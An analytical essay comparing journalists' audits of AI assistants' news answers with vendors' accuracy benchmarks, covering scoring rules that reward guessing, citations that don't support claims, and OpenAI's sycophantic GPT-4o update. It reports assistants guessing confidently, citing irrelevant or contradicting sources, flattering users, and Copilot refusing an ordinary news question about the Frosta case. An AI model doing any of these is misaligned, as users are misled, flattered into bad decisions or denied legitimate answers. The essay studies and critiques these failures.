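In the EBU audit, 36 of every 100 ChatGPT answers failed. About 16 of those 36 had no significant inaccuracy but failed for another reason, most often sourcing. OpenAI's test would have passed nearly all of these 16, because its grader doesn't check the links.

The contrast is sharper between the Tow Center's February 2025 test, in which ChatGPT's search function got 67% of the excerpts wrong, and OpenAI's SimpleQA result a month later, in which GPT-4o with the new search tool got 90% of the questions right. In its announcement of the tool, *New tools for building agents*, OpenAI promised developers "clear and relevant citations from the web". The 90% score is not evidence of such citations, because on SimpleQA the model can use any page that contains the fact, and the grader never checks which page it used. The Tow Center's question could only be answered with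 one particular article and its address.

Some of this difference is a matter of taste. The EBU's rule about missing links is strict, and some users may not care whether a correct answer has one. A link to a page that contradicts the answer is a more serious fault. ChatGPT told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that the European Union had repeatedly raised concerns about the rule of law in Hungary, but the EBU points out that the SRF article it cited described the EU as reluctant to criticise Hungary. The statement may well be true, and an AI grader with web access would probably find support for it, but a reader who followed the link would find an article that contradicts it.

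### Fixed facts, changing stories and search

The benchmarks exclude the kind of question that gave the assistants the most trouble in the EBU's study. Leaving sourcing aside, the six questions with the highest failure rates averaged 44%, and the six with the lowest averaged 15%. Comparing the two ends of a list of 30 exaggerates the effect of freshness, and some of the hard questions, such as whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator, were hard for other reasons. But an assistant's error rate on a benchmark with questions mostly like the easy six could be a third of its rate on one with questions like the hard six.

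Search, however, lowers the error rates. GPT-4o answered 52% of SimpleQA's questions wrongly without search and no more than 10% with it. OpenAI also tested its reasoning model o3 on biographies of well-known people. When o3 relied on memory, 24.2% of its claims were false, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. With browsing, the rate was 5.7%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. On questions about general concepts, browsing lowered o3's rate only from 5.9% to 4.5%.

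A benchmark run without search can make a model look worse than the product built on it. Futurism reported that an internal Google analysis found that Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time, and that Google said its AI Overviews were more accurate because they draw on search results.

How much search helps depends on what it finds. Nearly every relevant page agrees on a fact that hasn't changed since 2010, but most pages that give an earthquake's death toll are out of date within weeks, so search can supply the wrong number as readily as the right one. The 90% on SimpleQA is therefore weak evidence of how GPT-4o with search would do on a developing story.

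### The model and the product

OpenAI publishes error rates for each model, but ChatGPT users don't always know which model will answer. When GPT-5 came out, ChatGPT automatically chose between its fast and thinking models based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, and switched to smaller versions when a user reached a usage limit. The fast model made a major error in 11.6% of its responses, and the thinking model did so in 4.8%. The error rate for a particular user would have depended on how often each model answered, which OpenAI didn't publish in the GPT-5 system card.

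Error rates also depend on the settings and the model tested. OpenAI measured the accuracy figures in *Introducing GPT-5.2* with reasoning effort set to the maximum and search switched on. Its card for the GPT-5.6 update of August 2026 covers both Sol, which paying users can choose, and Luna, the free default. On difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, OpenAI found that both models' error rates were around 60% lower than those of the previous default, GPT-5.5 Instant. On typical prompts that ask for many facts, and on conversations that users had flagged, Sol's error rates were also roughly 60% lower, but Luna's were only about 30% lower, so Sol's figures overstate the improvement for free users.

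### AI graders and journalists

The choice of grader is the difference whose effect is hardest to estimate, because nobody has published a comparison in which journalists and a vendor's AI model graded the same answers about the news. OpenAI concluded that its grader was usually right when it disagreed with people about a claim. If so, an AI grader may be stricter than a person who checks quickly. But the EBU's journalists did not check quickly, and they knew the subjects and languages they were grading.

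When most claims are true, a small grading bias can greatly change the measured error rate. If 5% of claims are false, and a grader catches all of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the true claims, the measured error rate nearly doubles, to almost 10%. Journalists' grades can have the same problem.

The EBU could test this with little extra work. Its members saved the text of every answer with its source links, and OpenAI has published the instructions its AI grader followed for LongFact. Running the 2,709 answers through the same procedure would show how many inaccuracies the journalists found but the grader missed, and how many the grader found but the journalists missed. The grader would have to judge each answer by the facts of May or June 2025, which is difficult with a live web search.

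### Three error rates from one set of answers

The start-up Oumi's study of Google's AI Overviews for the *New York Times* has best combined the two kinds of test so far. It used a vendor's questions and checked the sources as an audit would. Oumi entered SimpleQA's questions into Google with an automated browser, once in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the overviews, and again in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3. For each overview, Oumi's software took a screenshot, converted the image to text and downloaded the linked passages.

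GPT-5 then judged whether the overview contained the right answer. Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, judged whether the cited passages supported each claim. Oumi calls an overview "trustworthy" if it answers the question correctly and the passages support everything in it.

| What counts as a failure | Failure rate with Gemini 3 |
|---|---|
| An overview that doesn't answer the question correctly | 9% |
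| A claim that the cited passages don't support | 33% |
| An overview that is wrong, or has at least one unsupported claim | 61% |

The three rates come from the same test, so a vendor could truthfully report the first while an auditor reports the last. Oumi's headline figure, that 50% of overviews are untrustworthy, matches none of the three and seems to refer to the overviews that were correct but not fully supported, which were about 51% of the total.

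Accuracy and support also moved in opposite directions when Google changed models. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the share of correct overviews rose from 85% to 91%, while the share of those correct overviews that lacked full support rose from 37% to 56%. The share that was both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% to 40%.

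Some of the wrong answers resemble those in the EBU's study. When asked about Yo-Yo Ma and the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google found the right website, which listed him as a member, but answered that there was no record of his induction. The overview gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the opening year of the Bob Marley Museum, and drew on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information. Facebook was the second most common source in the test and Reddit the fourth.

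Oumi probably overstates the share of claims in AI Overviews that are unsupported. It compared each claim only with the highlighted passages, page titles and addresses, so it counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence was elsewhere on the page. Oumi acknowledges that it can't know what text Gemini received. It also excluded any overview with a link that didn't point to a passage it could locate, and those overviews may have been better or worse than the rest. Washington University researchers who compared AI Overviews with the pages they cited found that about one claim in nine was unsupported, compared with Oumi's one in three. They used different searches, but checking whole pages rather than passages could account for much of the gap.

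The AI grader is a smaller worry. Oumi checked HallOumi's work by hand on 25 accurate overviews and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. The sample is small, but the grader would have to be wrong far more often for its errors to account for a third of all claims. Oumi does have a commercial interest, since it offers tools for building models like HallOumi and advertises them in its account of the study. The *Times* also competes with Google's summaries for readers.

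Google's spokesman, Ned Adriance, said that the study had "serious holes". He objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and that its questions don't reflect what people search for. The wrong answers can't explain much of the 9% error rate. OpenAI estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty, so even if all of them counted against Google, the rate would fall only to about 6%. Oumi adds that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on Google's corrected version. A wrong reference answer also doesn't affect whether a cited passage supports a claim.

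The second objection is fair. Few people ask Google who won an obscure engineering award, and OpenAI chose the questions because models got them wrong, so AI Overviews may do better on everyday searches. The study also provides no evidence about how accurately AI Overviews answer questions about the news.

### Definitions and defects

The vendors can reasonably argue that the audits' headline figures overstate how often their products mislead people. The Tow Center's task was unusual, as Columbia Journalism Review admitted, and the EBU told the assistants which broadcaster to use. The EBU also included an answer in its 45% figure if it had a serious fault on any one criterion. Vendors also have to consider everything people use an assistant for, and news is a small part of that.

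Some of the products had also changed by the time the EBU published its results in October 2025. Free ChatGPT had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5, whose fast model gave 44% fewer responses with a major error on OpenAI's realistic prompts. If the same improvement applied to the EBU's questions, ChatGPT's rate of significant inaccuracies would have fallen from 20% to about 11%. But nearly a quarter of its answers had a significant sourcing issue, and OpenAI's figures give no evidence that these became rarer. Google can't argue that the EBU tested an outdated model, because the free version of Gemini, the assistant with the worst results, still ran on the model the EBU had tested, 2.5 Flash.

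Vendors' tests also use unusual prompts. OpenAI chose the prompts in its August 2026 card to provoke errors and warned that the results don't reflect how common errors are in everyday use. The EBU's questions came from real searches, and apart from the instruction about sources, they are closer to what people ask about the news than anything the vendors have published.

The auditors' main argument is that people use the product, not the benchmark. A reader who gets last year's election result has a wrong answer, whether the error came from the model, an old page found by the search, or routing that never ran a search. A test that uses one fixed model, turns search on and asks about settled facts excludes several causes of such errors. The EBU tested free versions because it argues that accurate news should be available to people who don't pay. Free versions are also the better choice for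 measuring what people see, since most use the default.

Some of the differences come only from definitions. Counting answers with errors instead of individual false claims raises the error rate for the same set of answers, and so does including minor errors along with major ones. Averaging four assistants equally does not give the error rate of any particular one. If the auditors and the companies both published the number of claims per answer and a separate rate for each kind of fault, readers could convert between their figures.

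Because of the other differences, an accuracy test like OpenAI's would miss real defects, such as a link that doesn't support the sentence before it, a list of sources the assistant never used, or an expert's opinion credited to a broadcaster. It would often miss an answer that leaves out a fact the reader needed. It could catch an outdated answer, but only if the prompts included enough questions about changing events. Converting the audits' numbers into the companies' units would make the factual error rates look much more alike, as the two figures of about 20% for GPT-4o suggest, but the sourcing problems would remain.

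### The missing baseline

None of the three organisations had its graders rate ordinary search results or human-written news summaries the way they rated the assistants' answers. The Tow Center used only excerpts that Google could trace, so Google was certain to succeed. NPR compared chatbots with search engines, but only on foreign propaganda. The Decoder pointed out the same gap in Oumi's study, which can't show whether people would have found better answers by reading the search results themselves.

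OpenAI usually compares a new model with its own previous one, which shows improvement, while the auditors compare answers with a faultless answer, which shows the faults that remain. Readers can't use either comparison to decide whether to ask an assistant or do something else.

The EBU could mix journalists' answers in with the assistants', but a fair comparison would be hard to design. Many broadcast reports and newspaper articles contain no links to sources, and under the EBU's rule about links, every one of them would have a significant sourcing issue. Journalists writing answers for the test would include links if the instructions asked for them, but those answers would then be better sourced than most of the journalism that people read.

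Search results are hard to grade the same way because a page of links isn't an answer. A search for the death toll in Myanmar would also return old figures, but each article has a date and a publisher, so the reader can pick the latest. An assistant may merge several articles into one sentence with no date. To compare the two, researchers would have to give people the questions, let half use a search engine and half an assistant, and grade what they believed at the end. This would measure the most important outcome and account for whether people check the links, but it would need hundreds of participants.

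Without a baseline, the 45% is good evidence that the assistants' answers had many serious faults, but much weaker evidence that people who use assistants are worse informed than they would otherwise be. The assistants' 20% rate of significant inaccuracy would look very bad if the rate for careful journalists working quickly were 2%, but ordinary if it were 15%. The EBU asks what level of performance would be "good enough", but there is currently nothing to measure that against.

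Error rates alone would not be enough to compare assistants with newsrooms because, as the EBU rightly points out, newsrooms have procedures for correcting their mistakes. A broadcaster that publishes a wrong death toll can change the article and add a note for later readers, whereas an assistant gives its wrong answer to one person in a conversation no editor will see.

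## What the audits can show about companies' internal metrics

An internal metric is a measurement that a vendor uses to develop or release a product but doesn't fully publish. In the Tow Center's February 2025 test, 154 of the links in Grok 3's 200 replies led to error pages. If a few researchers could find that easily, xAI seems either to have had no metric that caught dead links, or to have had one and released the product anyway. The same argument applies to many of the faults the audits found.

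Auditors can't tell whether a company failed to count dead links or counted them and launched the product anyway, because they see only the finished answers. The company may also have measured dead links correctly but on different questions. Dead links may have been much rarer in ordinary answers than in the Tow Center's unusual task.

How much an audit suggests about a company's internal metrics depends on the kind of fault it finds. Software can easily check whether a link opens or whether quoted words appear on the cited page, so a company can't plausibly say that these faults are too hard to measure. Judging whether an answer about Viktor Orbán has enough context takes someone who knows the subject, and a company may have no good metric for that in most languages.

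Repeated audits can also rule out ignorance as an explanation for continuing errors. OpenAI may not have known in October 2024 how badly its new search function handled quotations, but by late November the Tow Center had told the company what it had observed. Yet ChatGPT misidentified most of the excerpts in February 2025, and nearly a quarter of its answers in the EBU's study that summer had a significant sourcing issue. OpenAI may have underestimated the problem or failed to fix it in time.

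### Why scoring can reward guessing

A metric can make a product worse without anyone intending it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this has happened with the benchmarks AI companies compete on. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The EBU cites the paper as a possible explanation for why assistants so rarely express doubt.

The first half of the argument concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. Some facts, such as spelling, follow patterns that a model can learn, while others, such as a stranger's birthday, do not. The paper proves that a model's error rate in writing valid statements is at least roughly twice its error rate in the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. For facts without a pattern, the error rate should be at least about the share of those facts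 that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, a model just after pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

Companies then train the model further, partly to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that many survive because of how models are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can gain a point but never lose one, so a model that always guesses will score higher than one that knows the same things but admits when it doesn't know. They examined ten widely used benchmarks and found nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but might still rank "I don't know" below an answer with made-up details.

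Web search reduces the number of questions a model has to guess at, but when a search finds nothing convincing, right-or-wrong scoring still favours a guess.

### A penalty for wrong answers

The paper's remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The test's designer chooses a threshold *t*, the confidence a model should have before it answers. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

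If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

This is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*, so answering raises the model's expected score only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. At *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2.

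Under this rule, ChatGPT did far worse on the Tow Center's second test than an assistant that declined every query, which would have scored zero. ChatGPT answered all 200 queries and got 134 wrong. Even if the other 66 count as right, although some were incomplete, its score at *t* = 0.75 is 66 − 3 × 134, or −336.

The table shows the same replies under other thresholds and adds Copilot, which declined 104 queries. It counts Copilot's 14 partly correct replies as wrong, the harshest way to score them.

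| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | ChatGPT | Copilot | Declining everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 66 | 16 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 21 | −11 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −68 | −64 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −336 | −224 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1,140 | −704 | 0 |

On accuracy alone, ChatGPT looks about four times as good as Copilot. At a threshold of 0.5 they score almost the same, and at 0.75 Copilot scores much higher. A company that tracked only accuracy would have had no reason to make ChatGPT decline to answer more often.

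The table isn't a fair test of either product, because the prompts didn't mention the penalties. It also doesn't show that ChatGPT could identify which of its answers were guesses. It expressed doubt in only 15 replies. Even if all 15 were wrong and it had declined those queries instead, its score at 0.75 would have risen only to −291.

In a later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of score affects development. They gave SimpleQA's questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, then added a simple safeguard in which each model answered twice and declined if its answers disagreed. The safeguard reduced wrong answers for all four models, but it also reduced right ones, so a team that judged it by accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated how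 much credit declining would earn, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty tested.

The models declined more often when the stated stakes were higher, but not often enough. Kalai and colleagues report that without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by never answering. A model that judged its confidence correctly would not have scored below zero, because it could always decline. Changing the score therefore rewards models for admitting doubt, but they also need to judge accurately when their answers are likely to be wrong.

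### Limits of the argument

The paper shows that public benchmarks reward guessing, but not that any vendor based a release decision on them. OpenAI's private tests might penalize wrong answers heavily. In its own summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI concedes that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations, but maintains that most evaluations encourage guessing.

Other researchers accept the point about incentives but give it less weight or apply it more narrowly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), some errors are unavoidable because of imperfect data and basic limits on what models can do, and scoring makes the problem worse. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same flaw in four popular benchmarks but notes that the argument is stronger for multiple-choice questions, where even a random guess is sometimes right. A web address is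 nearly impossible to guess at random, so accuracy scoring gives a model that doesn't know the address almost no reward for inventing one, but no penalty either.

The theory of pretraining also fits news poorly. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework that Kalai and Santosh Vempala built on in the 2025 paper defines truth only by what the source documents contain. A model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" in this sense if it states something that isn't in Wikipedia. The 2025 paper treats errors more generally, but its proofs still assume error-free training text. The statement that Francis is pope was true when people wrote it and appeared in many documents, so neither version explains why an assistant repeated it in May 2025.

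A penalty also might not have prevented confident mistakes of this kind. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini called the idea a misconception and suggested the user might have been thinking of science fiction. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the space station after their spacecraft malfunctioned. A penalty would have changed Gemini's answer only if Gemini had some sign that it might be wrong.

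Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores how serious an error is. This sorting also leaves out most of what the EBU graded, including whether the links are right.

Companies have changed some of their tests, but it's hard to credit the paper for this. OpenAI's GPT-5 was already leaving more questions unanswered a month before the paper came out. Anthropic's April 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.7 counted abstentions separately from wrong answers. OpenAI's recent system cards report how often responses contain an error. This measure has the opposite weakness, since a model can presumably improve its rate by saying less. None of these changes adopts the paper's main proposal, which was to add stated penalties to the benchmarks that companies already compete on.

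Guessing may also still be common. The website Live in the Future, a weak source for this claim, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored a record 57% accuracy on a knowledge test in April 2026. When it lacked the right answer, it reportedly gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten.

### Whether users reward citations that don't support the text

Vendors also measure quality by users' reactions. A user's vote is a proxy metric, an easily measured substitute for the quality the vendor wants. It works badly if users can't see an answer's faults.

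*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected such votes for AI models that search the web. Between 18 March and 8 May 2025, visitors to a public website typed their own questions, saw answers from two unnamed models and could vote for the answer they preferred. The researchers gathered about 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes on 13 models. They used a statistical model to estimate how each feature of an answer related to its chance of winning. A positive coefficient means that answers with more of the feature won more often.

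| Feature of the answer | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Greater length | 0.334 |
| More citations | 0.209 |
| More citations that support the claim | 0.29 |
| More citations that are irrelevant to the claim | 0.27 |
| More citations that contradict the claim | No significant effect |

Irrelevant citations were associated with winning a vote almost as strongly as citations that supported the claim. A vendor that trained or selected its products using such votes could end up rewarding what the Finnish broadcaster Yle called "ceremonial citations".

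The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The researchers describe their analysis as correlational, so voters may have been responding to something else that came with the citations, such as detail. They used an AI model to check whether citations supported the claims, and did so for only about 800 conversations. If the model often confused relevant citations with irrelevant ones, the two coefficients would look more alike than they should. The votes did partly reflect quality, since three experts who judged 100 samples agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from chance.

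A preference for citations also can't explain the EBU's most striking result, that Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. A company optimising for votes like these would get the opposite. The preference fits Perplexity's long source lists better, but there is no direct evidence that Perplexity lengthened them because users liked them.

### The sycophantic ChatGPT update

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of its internal metrics failing. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update made ChatGPT so sycophantic that it validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

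OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update's training and the checks before its release. In this stage of training, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

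Before the launch, OpenAI's prepared tests generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tries the new version and the company compares their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy, and it relied on the favourable numbers rather than the testers' impressions. In its first statement, which the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

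The company's metrics didn't detect the fault. Some employees noticed signs of it, but the company trusted the metrics, so the case falls somewhere between missing a fault and knowingly releasing it. It shows that a vendor's tests and user ratings can both look good when a product has a serious fault, though it doesn't establish that the same thing happened with answers about the news.

User ratings are probably even worse for detecting bad sourcing than for detecting flattery. Flattery is visible in the conversation, and OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of completing the release. But users have to open a link to discover that it is irrelevant, and those who don't may give a well-written answer a thumbs-up.

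OpenAI also wrote in the account that it had used its tests of hallucination and deception more to track overall progress than to block launches. So it measured factual errors, but a poor result would not necessarily have stopped a release. It published the account three weeks before the EBU's broadcasters began collecting answers from ChatGPT. OpenAI's description of these tests more directly supports the view that a vendor can know about errors and still release a product, at least for factual errors in general. OpenAI didn't disclose whether the tests covered current news or citations.

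OpenAI promised to treat hallucination as a possible reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It didn't specify what error rate would be too high, so outsiders can't check whether it has kept the promise.

### Other explanations for the errors

Some errors may have little to do with metrics, because when a publisher blocks an assistant's crawler, the vendor may know that an article is missing and have no permitted way to get it. But blocks can't explain most of the errors in the audits. The EBU's broadcasters lifted their blocks for the test, and no publisher in the Tow Center's second test had blocked Copilot's crawler in robots.txt. Even when blocked, an assistant could reply that it couldn't read the article instead of answering the question.

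Weak retrieval better explains many outdated answers and wrong articles, and most of the errors in Suzgun's test of newer chatbots. It doesn't explain most of the significant inaccuracies in the EBU's study, where the assistant cited the broadcaster's own content but misreported it. Even when weak retrieval explains how an error arose, it doesn't show whether the vendor had measured how often its search failed before releasing the product.

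Cost and speed limit what a free product can do, since every extra search or page takes time and computing power. Search Arena offers a little evidence that these limits affect the quality of answers. One Perplexity model, sonar-pro, won 63.9% of its contests on average with a large allowance for search results and 57.6% with a medium one. For GPT-4o the difference was not significant. These figures measure users' preferences rather than accuracy, and more material can also make citations worse, as Onweller and colleagues found when GPT-5.4 made many more searches. Paid products also did badly in the BBC's first test. If a vendor did accept more errors to save money, its internal metrics may have worked well.

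A vendor may also have deliberately made its assistant answer more questions. Refusals became rarer between the audits, and they have drawbacks too. When the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked Copilot about the Frosta case, one of the biggest news stories in Norway, Copilot replied that the topic seemed to be off-limits. The case involved a village doctor accused of abusing patients, and the EBU suspects that the subject of abuse triggered a safety rule.

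With a threshold of 0.25, the penalty calculation gives ChatGPT a score of 21 in the Tow Center's test, which is better than it would get by declining every question. A company might prefer that threshold if it expected users to check every link and so considered a wrong answer only a small nuisance. ChatGPT's behaviour is therefore consistent with either a metric that ignored wrong answers or a deliberate decision that they did little harm. That decision would be hard to defend for news, because people rarely click through to sources.

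Outsiders could partly test, without the vendors' help, whether assistants give wrong answers because they are overconfident or give them by default despite being able to detect that they are weak. The Tow Center could repeat its test and add an instruction to half the queries that a wrong answer loses three points and declining loses none. If an assistant then declined most of the excerpts it had been getting wrong, it had been able to detect its weak answers but gave them by default. If it kept answering wrongly, it probably couldn't detect them. The 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues suggests a mixture of the two.

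### What the vendors could disclose

Only the vendors have the evidence that would show why they released particular products with these faults. They would need to publish a fairly specific set of records, or show it to an independent reviewer.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the vendor measure the fault before release? | Dated test results for news questions, with separate rates for false claims, unsupported citations and dead links |
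| Did it release the product despite a poor result? | The error rates that would have blocked the launch, and the results at the time |
| Did blocking or weak retrieval cause the error? | Search logs for the audited answers, including the queries, the pages found and the pages the assistant failed to fetch |
| Did the vendor accept errors to save money or time? | Results for the same questions with larger search budgets |
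| Was the low refusal rate a deliberate choice? | Rates of right, wrong and declined answers at several stated penalties |

Releasing the search logs need not raise much of a privacy problem, because the auditors asked the questions themselves and could agree to the release. The organisers of a future audit could arrange the release with the vendors in advance, but would have to tell them about the test itself only after it ended, so that they couldn't prepare for it.

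Outsiders could not tell from logs alone whether the metrics had failed. Logs could show that ChatGPT found an article and misquoted it, but not whether OpenAI knew how often this happened. To learn that, outsiders would need the pre-launch test results and the minutes or criteria behind the decision to launch. Companies have understandable reasons to keep some of this private, since publishing a full set of test questions would help competitors and let developers train on the answers. Publishing error rates and release criteria would reveal much less.

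In the foreword to its 2025 study, the EBU called on AI developers to publish their results regularly "by language and market". The vendors' published averages would not reveal a bad result in a small language. The Georgian broadcaster GPB concluded from its part of the study that the assistants were weak at prioritising sources in languages other than English. Regular figures for each language would show whether Google, for example, could see the same weakness in Georgian that GPB's journalists saw. They would show what Google knew before a launch only if it also published results from that time.

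In July 2026, at a side event of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, the EBU called for "concrete, and enforceable accountability" from AI companies on the accuracy of AI-generated news. Advanced Television's account of the event includes no response from a vendor or a regulator. In its formal request to the Dialogue, the EBU instead asked governments to recognise public service media as a "trust anchor" in their national AI frameworks, which would help its members but would not require any company to publish an error rate.
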